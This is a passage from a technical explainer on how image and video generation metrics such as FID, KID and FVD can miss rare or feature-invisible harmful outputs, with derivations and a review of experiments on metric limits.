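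4. Set x_i = μ + C^{1/2}u_i. The vectors x_i have mean μ and covariance C^{1/2}C^{1/2} = C.

The vectors u_i are the corners of a regular simplex, which is a line segment in one dimension, an equilateral triangle in two and a regular tetrahedron in three. With one feature, they are −1 and +1, as in the fair coin example. With two features, they can be (1.41, 0), (−0.71, 1.22) and (−0.71, −1.22). Multiplying by C^{1/2} stretches the simplex to fit the reference.

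FID uses 2,048 features, so 2,049 feature vectors are enough to match the reference's mean and covariance. A generator that produced only 2,049 different images, equally often and with these features, would have a true FID of zero. In a test with 50,000 images, each would appear about 24 times. Fewer vectors would not be enough if the reference varies in all 2,048 directions, because n points vary in at most n − 1 directions.

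The simplex can also have any orientation before step 4, so there are infinitely many solutions. The calculation doesn't depend on what the images show, so all 2,049 could be harmful if harmful images with the required features exist.

### Derivation: how often one harmful image can recur at zero FID

Suppose instead that most outputs are harmless but the generator repeats one harmful image, with features h, as a share ε of its output. How large ε can be depends on how unusual the features are. The Mahalanobis distance D measures this by

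D² = (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ).

With one feature, D is the number of standard deviations between h and the mean. With many features, it measures the distance in each direction relative to how much the reference varies in that direction.

Write v = h − μ, and let μ_r and C_r be the mean and covariance of the remaining outputs. For the whole output to have mean μ, the rest must be shifted slightly away from the harmful image:

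μ_r = μ − ε/(1 − ε) · v.

For the whole output to have covariance C, the rest must satisfy

C_r = [C − ε/(1 − ε) · vvᵀ] / (1 − ε).

The repeated image adds variance in its own direction, so the rest must have less there. But no distribution can have a negative variance, and the expression in brackets avoids one in every direction exactly when ε/(1 − ε) · D² ≤ 1. Rearranging gives

ε ≤ 1/(1 + D²).

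For any share up to this limit, a suitable distribution for the rest exists, such as the normal distribution with mean μ_r and covariance C_r.

In the first section's table, the reference had mean 5 and variance 1, and the harmful image had the value 7. Its distance is D = 2, so it could make up as much as one fifth of the output. The other four fifths would all have to have the value 4.5. The output would then have the same mean as the reference, 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5, and the same variance, 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.

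Averaged over the reference images themselves, D² always equals the number of features, so for FID it is 2,048.

| D² of the harmful image | Largest share at zero FID | Copies in 50,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 501 | about 100 |
| 2,048 (the reference average) | 1 in 2,049 | about 24 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,001 | about 5 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 50,001 | about 1 |

At the largest share, the other outputs can't vary in one direction, which would be odd for a real generator. Smaller shares require much less adjustment of the other outputs. If one output in 50,000 is a harmful image with D² = 2,048, the rest need about 4% less variance than the reference in a single direction and a shift in the mean of less than a thousandth of a standard deviation. The limit on the share applies only to one repeated image. Different harmful images can offset each other, as the corners of the simplex do, so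 they can make up a larger share.

The main weakness of both derivations is that they allow any feature vector, while a generator produces images, and many feature vectors don't correspond to any image. For example, the simplex formula may give negative values, which Inception's last pooling layer never produces. Algebra can't show whether real pixels could produce a close enough match.

### Noise that scores better than photographs

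Chen tested this question with the noise images mentioned in the first section, starting from 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels. Chen then used gradient descent to change the pixels, keeping the Inception network fixed, to bring the mean and covariance of the images' features closer to those of an ImageNet reference set. Together the images have about 6.3 million colour values, about three times the 2.1 million means, variances and covariances that FID compares.

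The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 photographs that Chen had held out from the reference set. In a second run with CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, the noise scored 31.1 and the held-out photographs scored 76.0. KID was nearly zero for both the ImageNet noise and the held-out photographs.

The comparison favours the noise images in one respect. The optimisation fitted them to the reference sample, including its accidental features, and Chen then scored them against that same sample. The held-out photographs had no such advantage. Even real photographs score 58.6 because 512 images can vary in at most 511 of the 2,048 directions, so two sets of that size have quite different covariances by chance. Chen acknowledges the noise images' advantage and treats the significance test for this pair as purely descriptive. The noise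 images would probably score worse than 24.7 against a fresh reference sample.

In another experiment, Chen fitted a normal distribution to a reference sample of 2,500 feature vectors, reduced to 128 dimensions, and drew new vectors from it. For CIFAR-10, these artificial vectors had an FID of 1.16, compared with 2.52 for real held-out features. Across two image collections and two feature extractors, the artificial vectors' FID was 44% to 47% of the real ones'. A ratio near one half is expected because two independent real samples both contribute random error, while a distribution fitted to the reference already includes the reference's error. Much of the advantage over real data in these experiments may therefore come from fitting the sample.

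Chen also tested larger sets of feature vectors that were not computed from images. One set had 2,500 vectors in two separate clusters. Chen shifted and stretched the vectors until their mean and covariance equalled those of the reference sample. The FID was 0.003, compared with 19.5 for real held-out features. With Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it was 0.0024, compared with 25.9. These results follow from the formula, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show which images a generator can make.

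In a further version, Chen avoided the unfair advantage by building a two-cluster distribution with the mean and covariance of real CIFAR-10 features in general, without fitting it to the sample used for scoring.

| Feature vectors per set | FID, two clusters against real | FID, real against real |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| 25,000 | 2.00 | 1.99 |

More data lowered both scores by the same amount without separating them. Chen's own test, which uses the distances between individual feature vectors, detected the difference in all 20 repetitions with 2,000 vectors per set. Of Chen's experiments, this one gives the best evidence that a larger sample can't make up for a statistic that leaves out the relevant difference.

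### Limited discriminators have the same problem

FID compares a fixed list of averages, while the discriminator in a GAN is trained to find whatever differences it can. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a discriminator of limited size still can't catch every mismatch.

The "neural net distance" between two distributions is measured with discriminators of a given design, each of which assigns every image a number between 0 and 1. The distance is the largest gap that any of these discriminators can produce between its average output on one distribution and its average on the other. If the discriminators have p adjustable parameters, a random sample of roughly p/δ² real images (ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor) will almost certainly be within a distance δ of the full distribution. A generator that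 only reproduced this sample would also be within δ, however much of the real variety the sample lacked.

The proof uses the fact that discriminators with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal outputs. A finite number of them can therefore represent all the others, and in a large enough sample the average output of each one is close to its true value. Showing the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because the limit comes from its number of parameters. With a million parameters and δ = 0.1, p/δ² is 100 million images. That is a large collection, but the number of distinct kinds of image may grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

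The simplex needs only 2,049 feature vectors and gives a distance of exactly zero, but there may be no images with those features. The sets in the theorem do exist, since they consist of real images, but their distance from the full distribution is small rather than exactly zero. Because they are random samples of real images, they illustrate missing variety better than added harm.

Some distances, including the true Wasserstein distance, are zero only when two distributions are identical, but they can be impossible to estimate. Arora and colleagues considered a normal distribution in many dimensions, scaled so that most points lie about 1 unit from the centre. The Wasserstein distance between this distribution and a random sample from it remains at least 1.1 units unless the sample grows faster than any fixed power of the number of dimensions. Two samples from the same distribution would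 then look far apart. FID and the neural net distance can be estimated because they compare only some properties of the distributions, but this means they miss some differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a small distance of this restricted kind can mean either that the distributions are close or that the discriminators are too weak to tell them apart.

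### Would an ordinary generator produce such a match?

Like the optimised textures in the previous section, the simplex and Chen's noise images don't show what an ordinary generator would produce. Arora and colleagues caution that ordinary training may not find a solution even if one exists.

There is some evidence, however, that training exploits what the comparison leaves out. An experiment in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) varied only the size of the discriminator. The variety of the generator's outputs grew almost in proportion to that size before levelling off, which suggests that the generators learned about as much variety as the discriminator could enforce. The experiment covered only one network design, and the paper describes it as a crude first test.

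Developers also choose generators by their FID. Heusel and colleagues tuned their learning rates partly by checking that FID kept falling, and stopped training when the best models no longer improved. For one type of GAN, they computed FID every 1,000 training steps. Choosing among a few hundred versions of a generator could never produce Chen's noise images, but it favours versions whose remaining errors have little effect on FID. Training a generator directly on a Fréchet distance, as some researchers now do, favours such generators much more strongly.

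Compensation can also happen without pressure from the metric. Many generators produce less varied images than the reference set, and outliers add variance. In Chen's test of BigGAN on ten ImageNet classes, the total variance of the generated features was 82% of that of the real ones. Suppose one feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the reference set, and a generator matches the mean but has a standard deviation of 0.9. Its FID is 0.0100. If one output in a thousand is then replaced with a harmful image at the value 5, the mean rises to 0.005 and the standard deviation to about 0.913, so the FID improves by about a quarter, to 0.0075.

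The same happens with many features if the generator's covariance is the reference's scaled down uniformly, the share of harmful images is small, and those images lie further from the mean than the average output. Real generators don't lose variety evenly in all directions, so in practice harmful images could raise or lower FID. An exact match by accident remains very unlikely, but a harmful image can go unnoticed without one if it adds variance that the generator was missing.

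## What the feature extractor keeps and discards

Image sets with different content can get the same FID if their features have equal means and covariances. The feature extractor may also give different images the same features, depending on what it learned in training.

### From a photograph to 2,048 numbers

Inception-v3 is an image classifier trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, including dog breeds, vehicles and household objects. Training adjusts the network's weights to predict the right class for as many photographs as possible. The features therefore tend to keep details that help separate the classes, but they can lose other details without making the predictions worse.

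Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, point out how close the features are to the class predictions. Just before the last pooling layer, the network has 2,048 grids of 8 by 8 values, and each grid A^k records how strongly one feature responds at 64 positions. The pooling layer replaces each grid with its average,

f_k = (1/64) Σ_ij A^k_ij,

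and these 2,048 averages are the features that FID uses. To predict a class, the network only has to multiply them by a matrix, add a constant for each class and convert the results to probabilities.

Like the Gram matrices of texture models, averaging over positions discards spatial arrangement except within the image patch that each response covers. This loses a lot of information, because a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, 96 times as many as its features.

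### Images with equal features are interchangeable

A metric built on a feature extractor φ depends only on the features φ(x_1), …, φ(x_n) of the generated images and the features of the reference set. If a harmful image x′ has the same features as a harmless image x, replacing x with x′ therefore leaves the score unchanged. This is true of FID, KID and even an exact Wasserstein distance between the feature distributions. It remains true however large the sample is, and even if x′ replaces x throughout the output.

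*Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* expresses the same limit in terms of information. An image x reveals at least as much about its quality q as its features φ(x) do, which the paper writes as I(q; x) ≥ I(q; φ(x)), where I is mutual information. The paper proposes replacing the features with tokens, which are entries from a learned visual vocabulary, but the inequality applies to tokens too. Each image gets 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096, which hold at most 1,536 bits. Any extractor this compact must give some different images the same description, so the practical question is which differences it loses.

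### Does Inception encode texture?

Researchers give conflicting answers. The code distributions paper divides an image into its content x_s and its appearance x_a, and splits the information in the features into two parts:

I(x_s, x_a; φ(x)) = I(x_s; φ(x)) + I(x_a; φ(x) | x_s).

The paper argues that recognition training increases the part about content and reduces the part about appearance, because a photo of a dog is still labeled "dog" when it is blurred or its texture changes. It infers this from the aim of the training and doesn't measure either part for Inception.

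In *TRIG*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) removed fine detail from an image and found that its Inception features changed only slightly, as did its features in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They show this in a figure but give no numbers. They then built their own metric, TRIG, on a network trained to distinguish real textures from synthetic ones. To test it, they sorted images into 24 groups by how realistic people found them and measured each group's distance from 1,000 real photographs. The distance should fall as the images look more real, so a good metric should have a rank correlation with perceived realism close to −1. TRIG's correlation was −0.747, while FID's was +0.269, meaning that FID tended to rise as the images looked more real.

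A sample of 1,000 photographs is small for FID, so its exact correlation means little. Xu and colleagues showed the effect of the features more clearly by changing one part of TRIG at a time. The correlation was −0.590 when they replaced TRIG's distance with a Fréchet distance, and +0.349 when they replaced its network, pre-trained on textures, with one pre-trained on ImageNet pictures.

The opposing evidence comes from research on how networks recognise objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested people and networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly went by shape, while the networks mostly went by texture. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes a network that adds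 up evidence from small patches without using their positions and still classifies ImageNet photographs well. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cite the Geirhos paper as a reason to doubt that FID's features match human perception.

The two views are easier to reconcile if "texture" means something different in each. Spots help identify a leopard, so training should make the features respond to them. Sharpness and camera noise vary within every class, so they are much less useful for classification. A network could therefore rely heavily on the pattern of an animal's coat but barely respond to whether the individual hairs look real.

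None of these papers tests this explanation, and it is incomplete because Inception features evidently keep some information about appearance. Heusel and colleagues found that FID rose steadily as they added blur or noise, and even the way a tester resizes images can change FID noticeably.

### How ImageNet classes affect FID

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues studied which parts of an image affect FID most. They computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more, and calculated how sensitive FID was to the new image's features at each position. For generated faces, FID was typically most sensitive to regions outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception labelled many of the portraits "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard", and the sensitive regions were where those objects would be. For generated cats, the sensitive regions covered the animal better,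 because ImageNet has several cat classes.

The researchers then tried to lower FID without improving the images. They left the generator, StyleGAN2, unchanged and only chose which of its outputs to score. In one experiment, they chose images so that each label was Inception's top prediction as often as it was for the real photographs. In another, they generated 250,000 images, weighted them to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 using the weights as probabilities. The table gives the results for faces.

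| Choice of generated faces | FID | Fréchet distance with CLIP features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.30 | 2.76 |
| Label frequencies matched to real photographs | 4.70 | 2.74 |
| Weights adjusted to minimise FID | 1.78 | 2.64 |

Across five image collections, matching the labels lowered FID by 8% to 11%. Adjusting the weights lowered FID by 42% to 72%, but the CLIP version of FID fell by only 4% to 11%. KID fell about as much as FID, although the researchers had not optimised for KID. Images with large weights had visible faults about as often as images with small weights. The pictures may have improved a little, but far less than the fall in FID suggests.

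Unlike Chen's noise images, every image in this experiment was an ordinary output of an ordinary generator.

The effect can also arise by accident. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared StyleGAN2 with Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator uses a network trained on ImageNet. The two had similar FIDs, but Projected FastGAN produced more distorted faces, and the CLIP version of the metric rated it clearly worse. Projected FastGAN probably matched StyleGAN2's FID because its discriminator pushed it to reproduce the objects and patterns that ImageNet networks recognise. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) describes a similar case with two generators of celebrity faces. The paper judges one generator's images to be better, but the other had the better FID because the labels Inception assigned to its images were distributed more like those of real photographs.

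FID is more dependable for comparing similar generators. According to Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, it works well for tracking a training run and for comparing small changes to one design. They base this partly on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generators.

### What CLIP and DINOv2 features encode

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) applied the same kind of sensitivity map to other feature extractors, including DINOv2 and MAE. DINOv2 learned from unlabeled photographs, largely by giving matching features to different crops of the same picture. MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images.

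| Network | What it learned to do | Where the Fréchet distance was most sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Predict ImageNet classes | The object that matches the most likely class |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | A few main objects or facial features |
| DINOv2 | Give matching features to views of the same image | The overall structure, with emphasis on important objects |
| MAE | Fill in hidden parts of images | Textures and shapes across the whole picture |

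Stein and colleagues suggest that CLIP focuses on the main objects because captions rarely describe texture or finer detail. A newer classifier trained on more ImageNet classes had the same narrow focus as Inception, so this focus seems to come from training on labels rather than from Inception's age.

"Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment of diffusion models" recommends DINOv2 as the feature extractor. In its study of 41 generators, which included a large test with human judges, the Fréchet distance agreed much better with the judges when it used DINOv2 features. Replacing the Fréchet distance with a kernel distance made little difference to the ranking of the generators as long as the features stayed the same. The study also tested whether FID disagreed with the judges because it penalised realistic generators for a lack of variety, and found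 that variety didn't explain the disagreement.

Later results are less consistent. In a test of six generators in the code distributions paper, the Fréchet distance with DINO features matched human judgments less closely than ordinary FID did (a rank correlation of 0.657, against 0.771 for FID). In another test, with nine generators and a set of real images, it matched them more closely (0.782, against 0.648). With so few items to rank, neither difference is strong evidence. These tests measured how real or appealing the pictures looked, so a network can do well on them without encoding the details that make a picture harmful.

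### Training a generator on the distance itself

If a metric covers only some properties of an image, a generator trained to minimise it should improve mainly in those properties. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) test this in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* by training a generator on FID. This had seemed impractical because FID needs tens of thousands of images and a training step uses about a thousand. Their solution has four steps.

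1. The generator produces 1,024 images.
2. Their features update running averages, from which the program computes the mean and covariance.
3. The program computes the Fréchet distance between these statistics and those of the real training images.
4. It changes the generator's weights to reduce the distance, treating the contribution of earlier images as fixed.

The researchers used this method to continue training existing ImageNet generators. With Inception features, the largest version of each of three designs reached an FID of 0.72. By comparison, 50,000 real validation images that were not in the training data scored 1.68. This second score is a real-versus-real baseline, which compares two separate sets of real images. By FID, the generated images were therefore closer to the training photographs than the validation images were. Yet when people compared images in pairs, they still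 chose real photographs more often than the outputs of the best generator in the study.

Yang and colleagues therefore propose dividing the Fréchet distance between generated and training images by the distance between validation and training images. They calculate this ratio for each of six feature extractors and average the results: Inception-v3, CLIP, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 (another network trained on images and text) and ConvNeXt-v2. Real validation images score exactly 1. The table shows a smaller generator before and after training on different features.

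| Features used in the extra training | FID | DINOv2 ratio | CLIP ratio | Average of six ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.31 | 10.13 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 7.52 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.11 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.65 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training on Inception features cut FID by three quarters but the CLIP ratio by only a tenth. Training on DINOv2 worsened FID but improved the average ratio. In the largest version of this generator, training on Inception alone gave an FID of 0.72 and an average ratio of 4.86. Training on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together gave an FID of 0.77 and an average ratio of 1.89, the best for that generator at this image size.

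For JiT, a different design, training on Inception features improved FID from 3.71 to 0.76, but the average ratio worsened from 15.65 to 22.48. The researchers had also converted this generator from many refinement steps to one, which may explain some of that increase.

Generators can beat real photographs on FID without being trained to optimize it. In a table, Xu and colleagues report an FID of 1.482 for the generator RAR-XXL and 1.491 for a separate set of real images, although they write in the text that the real images were closest by every metric. On TRIG, the generator scored 0.981 and the real images 0.105.

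The average ratio also has weaknesses. Yang and colleagues read a ratio of 2 as "perceptually twice as far", but the Fréchet formula gives a squared distance, so the distance is only about 1.4 times as large. Three of the six extractors were also used to train the generator that scored 1.89, so that result is less independent than it looks. The ratio still compares only means and covariances, and a harmful detail that all six networks ignore would not affect it.

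### Splitting FID by direction

Even within one set of features, FID can depend heavily on a few properties of the images. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, show how to divide the score between them. They fit normal distributions to the reference and generated features, as FID does, and take the map T that turns the first distribution into the second with the least average squared movement. For a direction w of length one in feature space, the contribution is

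FD(w) = E[(w · (x − T(x)))²],

which is the average squared movement along w. By Pythagoras' theorem, the contributions of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole distance. Suppose two uncorrelated features differ only in that the mean of one shifts by 2 and the standard deviation of the other grows from 1 to 1.5. They contribute 4 and 0.25, so 94% of the distance of 4.25 comes from the shift in the mean.

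Lee and Kim applied this to images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had generated from COCO captions. The FID against COCO was 14.6, and a single direction accounted for 24.0% of it. The next two accounted for 3.8% and 2.5%. To interpret the main direction, they used CLIP to find COCO photographs at opposite ends of 24 photographic concepts, such as bright and dark, and calculated the difference in average Inception features between the two ends. The best match was a combination of concepts dominated by simple versus cluttered composition. Stable Diffusion's images were simpler than the COCO photographs and more often showed a single subject.

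The name is only approximate, because the fitted combination has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the direction and so accounts for about 55% of the direction's squared length. With DINOv2 features, the main direction again related to simple composition, but it accounted for 14.0% of the distance and the fit was weaker, with a cosine similarity of 0.41.

The same direction helps explain Lee and Pak's finding that more refinement steps gave better pictures but a worse FID on COCO. About two thirds of the increase in FID lay along this direction, because the extra steps made the compositions even simpler. Removing the difference along it would lower the FID by about 3.5 points without making any output safer.

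### Flicker in generated videos

The same problem affects the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which applies the FID formula to video features from I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a network can learn to recognise "playing saxophone" from the saxophone alone, without encoding how the musician moves.

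They tested this by distorting real videos in two ways. One version had the same distortion in every frame, while the other had a new random distortion of the same strength in each frame, which also made the video flicker. Frame quality was about equal, with FID computed on single frames differing by at most 1.1% between the versions. The flicker raised FVD by 3.6% for a collection of face videos and by 35.7% for time-lapse videos of the sky, with four other collections in between. FVD therefore registers flicker, but sometimes very weakly. In a separate demonstration, the flickering videos had slightly milder distortion in individual frames and got the better score (310.52, compared with 317.10).

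Ge and colleagues also used features from VideoMAE, which learns to fill in missing parts of videos rather than to name actions. With these features, adding flicker to one kind of distortion raised FVD five times as much as it had with the earlier features. Comparisons with related networks suggested that most of the improvement came from training without labels. *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (2025) notes that VideoMAE does not learn to predict what happens next, so it isn't specifically a model of motion either.

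Lee and Kim repeated the distortions and split the resulting distances by direction. For flickering videos with motion blur, the ten directions most associated with the look of the frames accounted for 66% of the distance with I3D features, while the ten most associated with flicker accounted for 27%. With VideoMAE features, the shares were 18% and 61%. The two groups of directions overlap, so the shares need not add up to 100%.

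### When a harmful detail barely moves the features

These experiments test quality and content in general, and none measures how much a harmful detail changes the features, though the networks' training gives some indication. A revolver should change Inception's features, because ImageNet has a class for revolvers. Inception's training task depended less on recognising a person's identity or age, although either can determine whether a picture is harmful. Similarly, a video metric that is insensitive to motion could miss an assault that is apparent only from how two people move.

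The effect of a harmful detail on FID can be bounded. Suppose a share ε of the outputs contains the detail, and removing it from any of these outputs would move that output's features by at most δ.

1. Removing the detail everywhere moves a share ε of the feature vectors by at most δ, so the average squared movement is at most εδ².
2. The FID between the original outputs and the cleaned ones is therefore at most εδ², because FID is never greater than the smallest average squared movement.
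3. The square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, so the detail can change the square root of the FID against any reference set by at most δ√ε.

For example, suppose δ = 0.05 and a generator's cleaned outputs have an FID of 4. The FID of its actual outputs must be between 3.98 and 4.02 if one in a hundred contains the detail, and between 3.80 and 4.20 if they all do. As δ approaches zero, the FID approaches 4 in both cases, so a detail that the features don't encode doesn't affect the score, however common it is.

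A tester could estimate δ for a particular kind of harm by editing the harmful detail out of some images and measuring how far their features move. A small δ would rule out using any metric based on those features to detect that harm, while a large δ would show only that such a metric could detect it if it appeared in enough of the outputs.

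## How small a harmful share can be before the metric cannot register it

Even when harmful outputs have clearly different features, there may be too few of them to affect the score. Suppose a generator matches the reference distribution P except for a harmful share ε, so that its output distribution is M = (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q is the distribution of harmful outputs. Some distances between M and P shrink in proportion to ε, and others in proportion to ε². If the harmful share falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the first kind of distance shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10,000.

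### Total variation and kernel distances

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. For any set A, M(A) − P(A) = ε(Q(A) − P(A)), so the distance between P and M is ε times the distance between P and Q. The distance between P and M is therefore at most ε, and it equals ε when P and Q do not overlap.

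Total variation distance also limits what any test can achieve, as Cai and Wu (2012) explain in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*. If a test uses a single output, its probabilities of raising a false alarm and of missing a real difference add up to at least 1 minus this distance. For a harmful share of 1 in 1,000, the sum is at least 0.999, compared with 1 for guessing without seeing the output, so useful evidence has to come from many outputs together.

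Squared kernel distances shrink faster. Let a be the average similarity between two outputs from P, b the average between two from Q, and c the average between one from each. Two outputs from M both come from P with probability (1 − ε)² and both from Q with probability ε²; otherwise there is one from each. The squared distance between P and M is therefore

a + [(1 − ε)²a + 2ε(1 − ε)c + ε²b] − 2[(1 − ε)a + εc] = ε²(a + b − 2c),

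which is exactly ε² times the squared distance between P and Q.

KID is a squared distance of this kind. In one of Chen's tests, a diffusion model limited to five refinement steps had a KID of 0.0789 against real CIFAR-10 images. If such outputs made up 1% of an otherwise perfect generator's output, its true KID would be 0.0000079. Two separate sets of 2,500 real CIFAR-10 images had an estimated KID of 0.000095, which is 12 times as large and due to chance alone.

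### The effect on FID

Let δ now stand for the difference between the mean features of the harmful outputs and those of the reference images, and |δ| for its length. The mean of M is shifted by εδ, so the first part of FID is ε²|δ|². If C and C_Q are the covariances of P and Q, the covariance of M is

(1 − ε)C + εC_Q + ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ.

The last term is the variance that comes from having two groups with different means. It lies entirely in the direction of δ.

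Suppose that the groups differ only in one direction, with |δ| = 10, and that each has a standard deviation of σ = 1 in that direction. The variance of M is then 1 + 100ε(1 − ε), and

FID = 100ε² + (√(1 + 100ε(1 − ε)) − 1)².

At ε = 1%, the mean contributes 0.01. The variance rises from 1 to 1.99, so the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.41, and this increase contributes about 0.17. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a direction in which both groups have a standard deviation of 0.01.

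| Harmful share | Mean term | Covariance term, σ = 1 | FID, σ = 1 | FID, σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | 0.094 |
| 0.01% | 0.000001 | 0.000025 | 0.000026 | 0.0082 |

Cutting the harmful share ε from 0.1% to 0.01% cuts FID by a factor of almost 100 when σ = 1, but only about 11 when σ = 0.01. The factors differ because FID compares standard deviations, which are square roots of variances. When the added variance is small compared with σ², the standard deviation grows by about ε|δ|²/(2σ), and squaring this gives a term proportional to ε². When σ² is negligible compared with the added variance, the standard deviation grows to about √ε·|δ|, and squaring this gives ε|δ|². The shift between these two cases happens at a share of roughly σ²/|δ|², which is 1 in 100 for σ = 1 and 1 in a million for σ = 0.01.

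FID is therefore most sensitive to harmful images that differ from the reference in a direction in which real images hardly vary. A feature that responds to something almost absent from the reference set could be such a direction. Even then, FID can't exceed ε times the average squared movement needed to turn P into Q. In this example the limit is 100ε, which is 0.01 when the harmful share is 0.01%.

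### Comparison with sampling error

All of these values are for unlimited images. In practice, two samples from the same distribution have slightly different means and covariances. FID squares the differences, so they can't cancel out and the score is too high on average. For example, if a single feature has standard deviation σ, the average squared difference between the mean of N images and the true mean is σ²/N.

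Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, derive the general result. They treat FID as a smooth function G of an average I that the tester estimates with some random error. The errors above and below I balance, but because G is curved, their effects on G don't. The average estimate is

G(I) + K/N + smaller terms,

where K depends on the curvature of G and on how much the generator's outputs vary.

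Chen's real-versus-real scores fit this pattern closely. The FID was 24.3 at 2,000 images and 1.99 at 25,000, and both scores equal about 49,000 divided by the number of images. At 50,000 images, the baseline would therefore be near 1. In the example with σ = 1, a harmful share of 1% adds less than a fifth of that baseline, and a share of 0.1% adds about 1/400 of it.

Chong and Forsyth found that the bias differs between generators, so a tester cannot subtract the same amount from every score. They plotted FID against 1/N for several GANs and got nearly straight lines with very different slopes. Two GANs with the same design, trained independently, changed places in the ranking as N changed. They conclude that no comparison at a fixed number of images is reliable. This is a fair warning about small differences in FID but too strong for large ones, since a bias of around 1 would not reverse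 the order of generators with FIDs of 4 and 15.

Their remedy is to compute FID for 15 subsets of different sizes, fit a straight line to the results against 1/N, where N is the number of images, and read off the value at 1/N = 0, which estimates the FID for unlimited images. This removes most of the bias, but the random variation between runs remains. In 50 runs with 50,000 new images each, the standard deviation of FID was between 0.041 and 0.058 for the five generators tested. Choosing the generator's random inputs more evenly reduced the standard deviation, with the largest drop, for one generator, from 0.056 to 0.042.

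In this example, with σ = 1, the harmful share must reach roughly 0.7%, or 350 of 50,000 images, to raise FID by 0.1, which is about two standard deviations. With σ = 0.01, it must reach just over 0.1%, or about 53 images. In both cases, a harmful share of 1 in 10,000 would change FID too little to distinguish from random variation.

FID detects large shares much more reliably. Chen removed two of the ten classes from CIFAR-10 and compared 200 of the remaining images with 200 from the full collection. With features reduced to 128 dimensions, FID detected the change in 93% of 300 repetitions. The full collection is the reduced one plus a 20% share from the removed classes, so the same mixture formula applies with the roles reversed.

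A real generator also has other faults, which affect how much a harmful share changes FID. Suppose its mean is already 1 unit from the reference mean in the direction of the harmful images, which lie 10 units further along. The mean term then grows from 1 to (1 + 10ε)² = 1 + 20ε + 100ε². At a share of 0.1%, this is an increase of about 0.02, which is eight times the 0.0025 in the table but still less than the usual variation between runs. If the generator's mean were off by 1 unit in the opposite direction, FID would fall by about 0.02. In an imperfect generator, a small harmful share can therefore change FID in proportion to ε, but it can improve the score as easily as worsen it, and the other outputs can even offset the change exactly, as shown earlier.

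### Why the log-likelihood barely changes

Dilution is most extreme with log-likelihood. In the example from Theis and colleagues in the first section, a generator that produced noise 99% of the time lost at most 4.61 nats (units of the natural logarithm). An image's log-likelihood grows roughly in proportion to its number of pixels, while this limit stays the same, so the loss per pixel becomes negligible for large images. The limit would be the same if the 99% were harmful images instead of noise.

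Testers compute the log-likelihood on real images, not on the generator's outputs, so extra outputs lower it only by taking probability away from real images. Missing content can lower it far more, since a single test image with zero probability makes the log-likelihood negative infinity. Theis and colleagues show the effect on training by fitting a single normal distribution to data with several clusters. Maximising the likelihood produced a broad distribution that gave a lot of probability to regions without data, whereas minimising a kernel distance produced one that fitted only one cluster.

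They also calculated what happens when someone uses such a mixture to fill in the missing part of a picture. The mixture then behaves almost entirely like whichever component better explains the visible part, even if that component supplies only 1% of unprompted samples. The same calculation applies to a rare harmful component. If x is the visible part, and p and q are the probability densities of the ordinary and harmful components, the odds that the completion comes from the harmful one are

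ε/(1 − ε) × q(x)/p(x).

A harmful share that is negligible in unprompted sampling can be very large for particular inputs. If the harmful component q supplies 1 in 100,000 unprompted outputs (ε), and the visible part is a million times as probable under q as under p, the odds that a completion comes from q are about 10 to 1. The harmful component would then supply about 91% of the completions. A ratio of a million is only 13.8 nats, which is small for images, where log-likelihoods can differ by thousands of nats.

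### When the sample contains no harmful output

If the harmful share ε is small enough, the sample may contain no harmful images. The chance that N independent outputs include none is (1 − ε)^N, or approximately e^(−Nε). For ε = 1 in 100,000 and N = 50,000, this is about 0.61. When the sample contains none, FID is exactly what it would be for a harmless generator that produced the same images, and no other method could detect the harm from that sample either. When one harmful image appears, it makes up 1 in 50,000 of the sample and adds only about 0.000001 to FID in the example with σ = 1.

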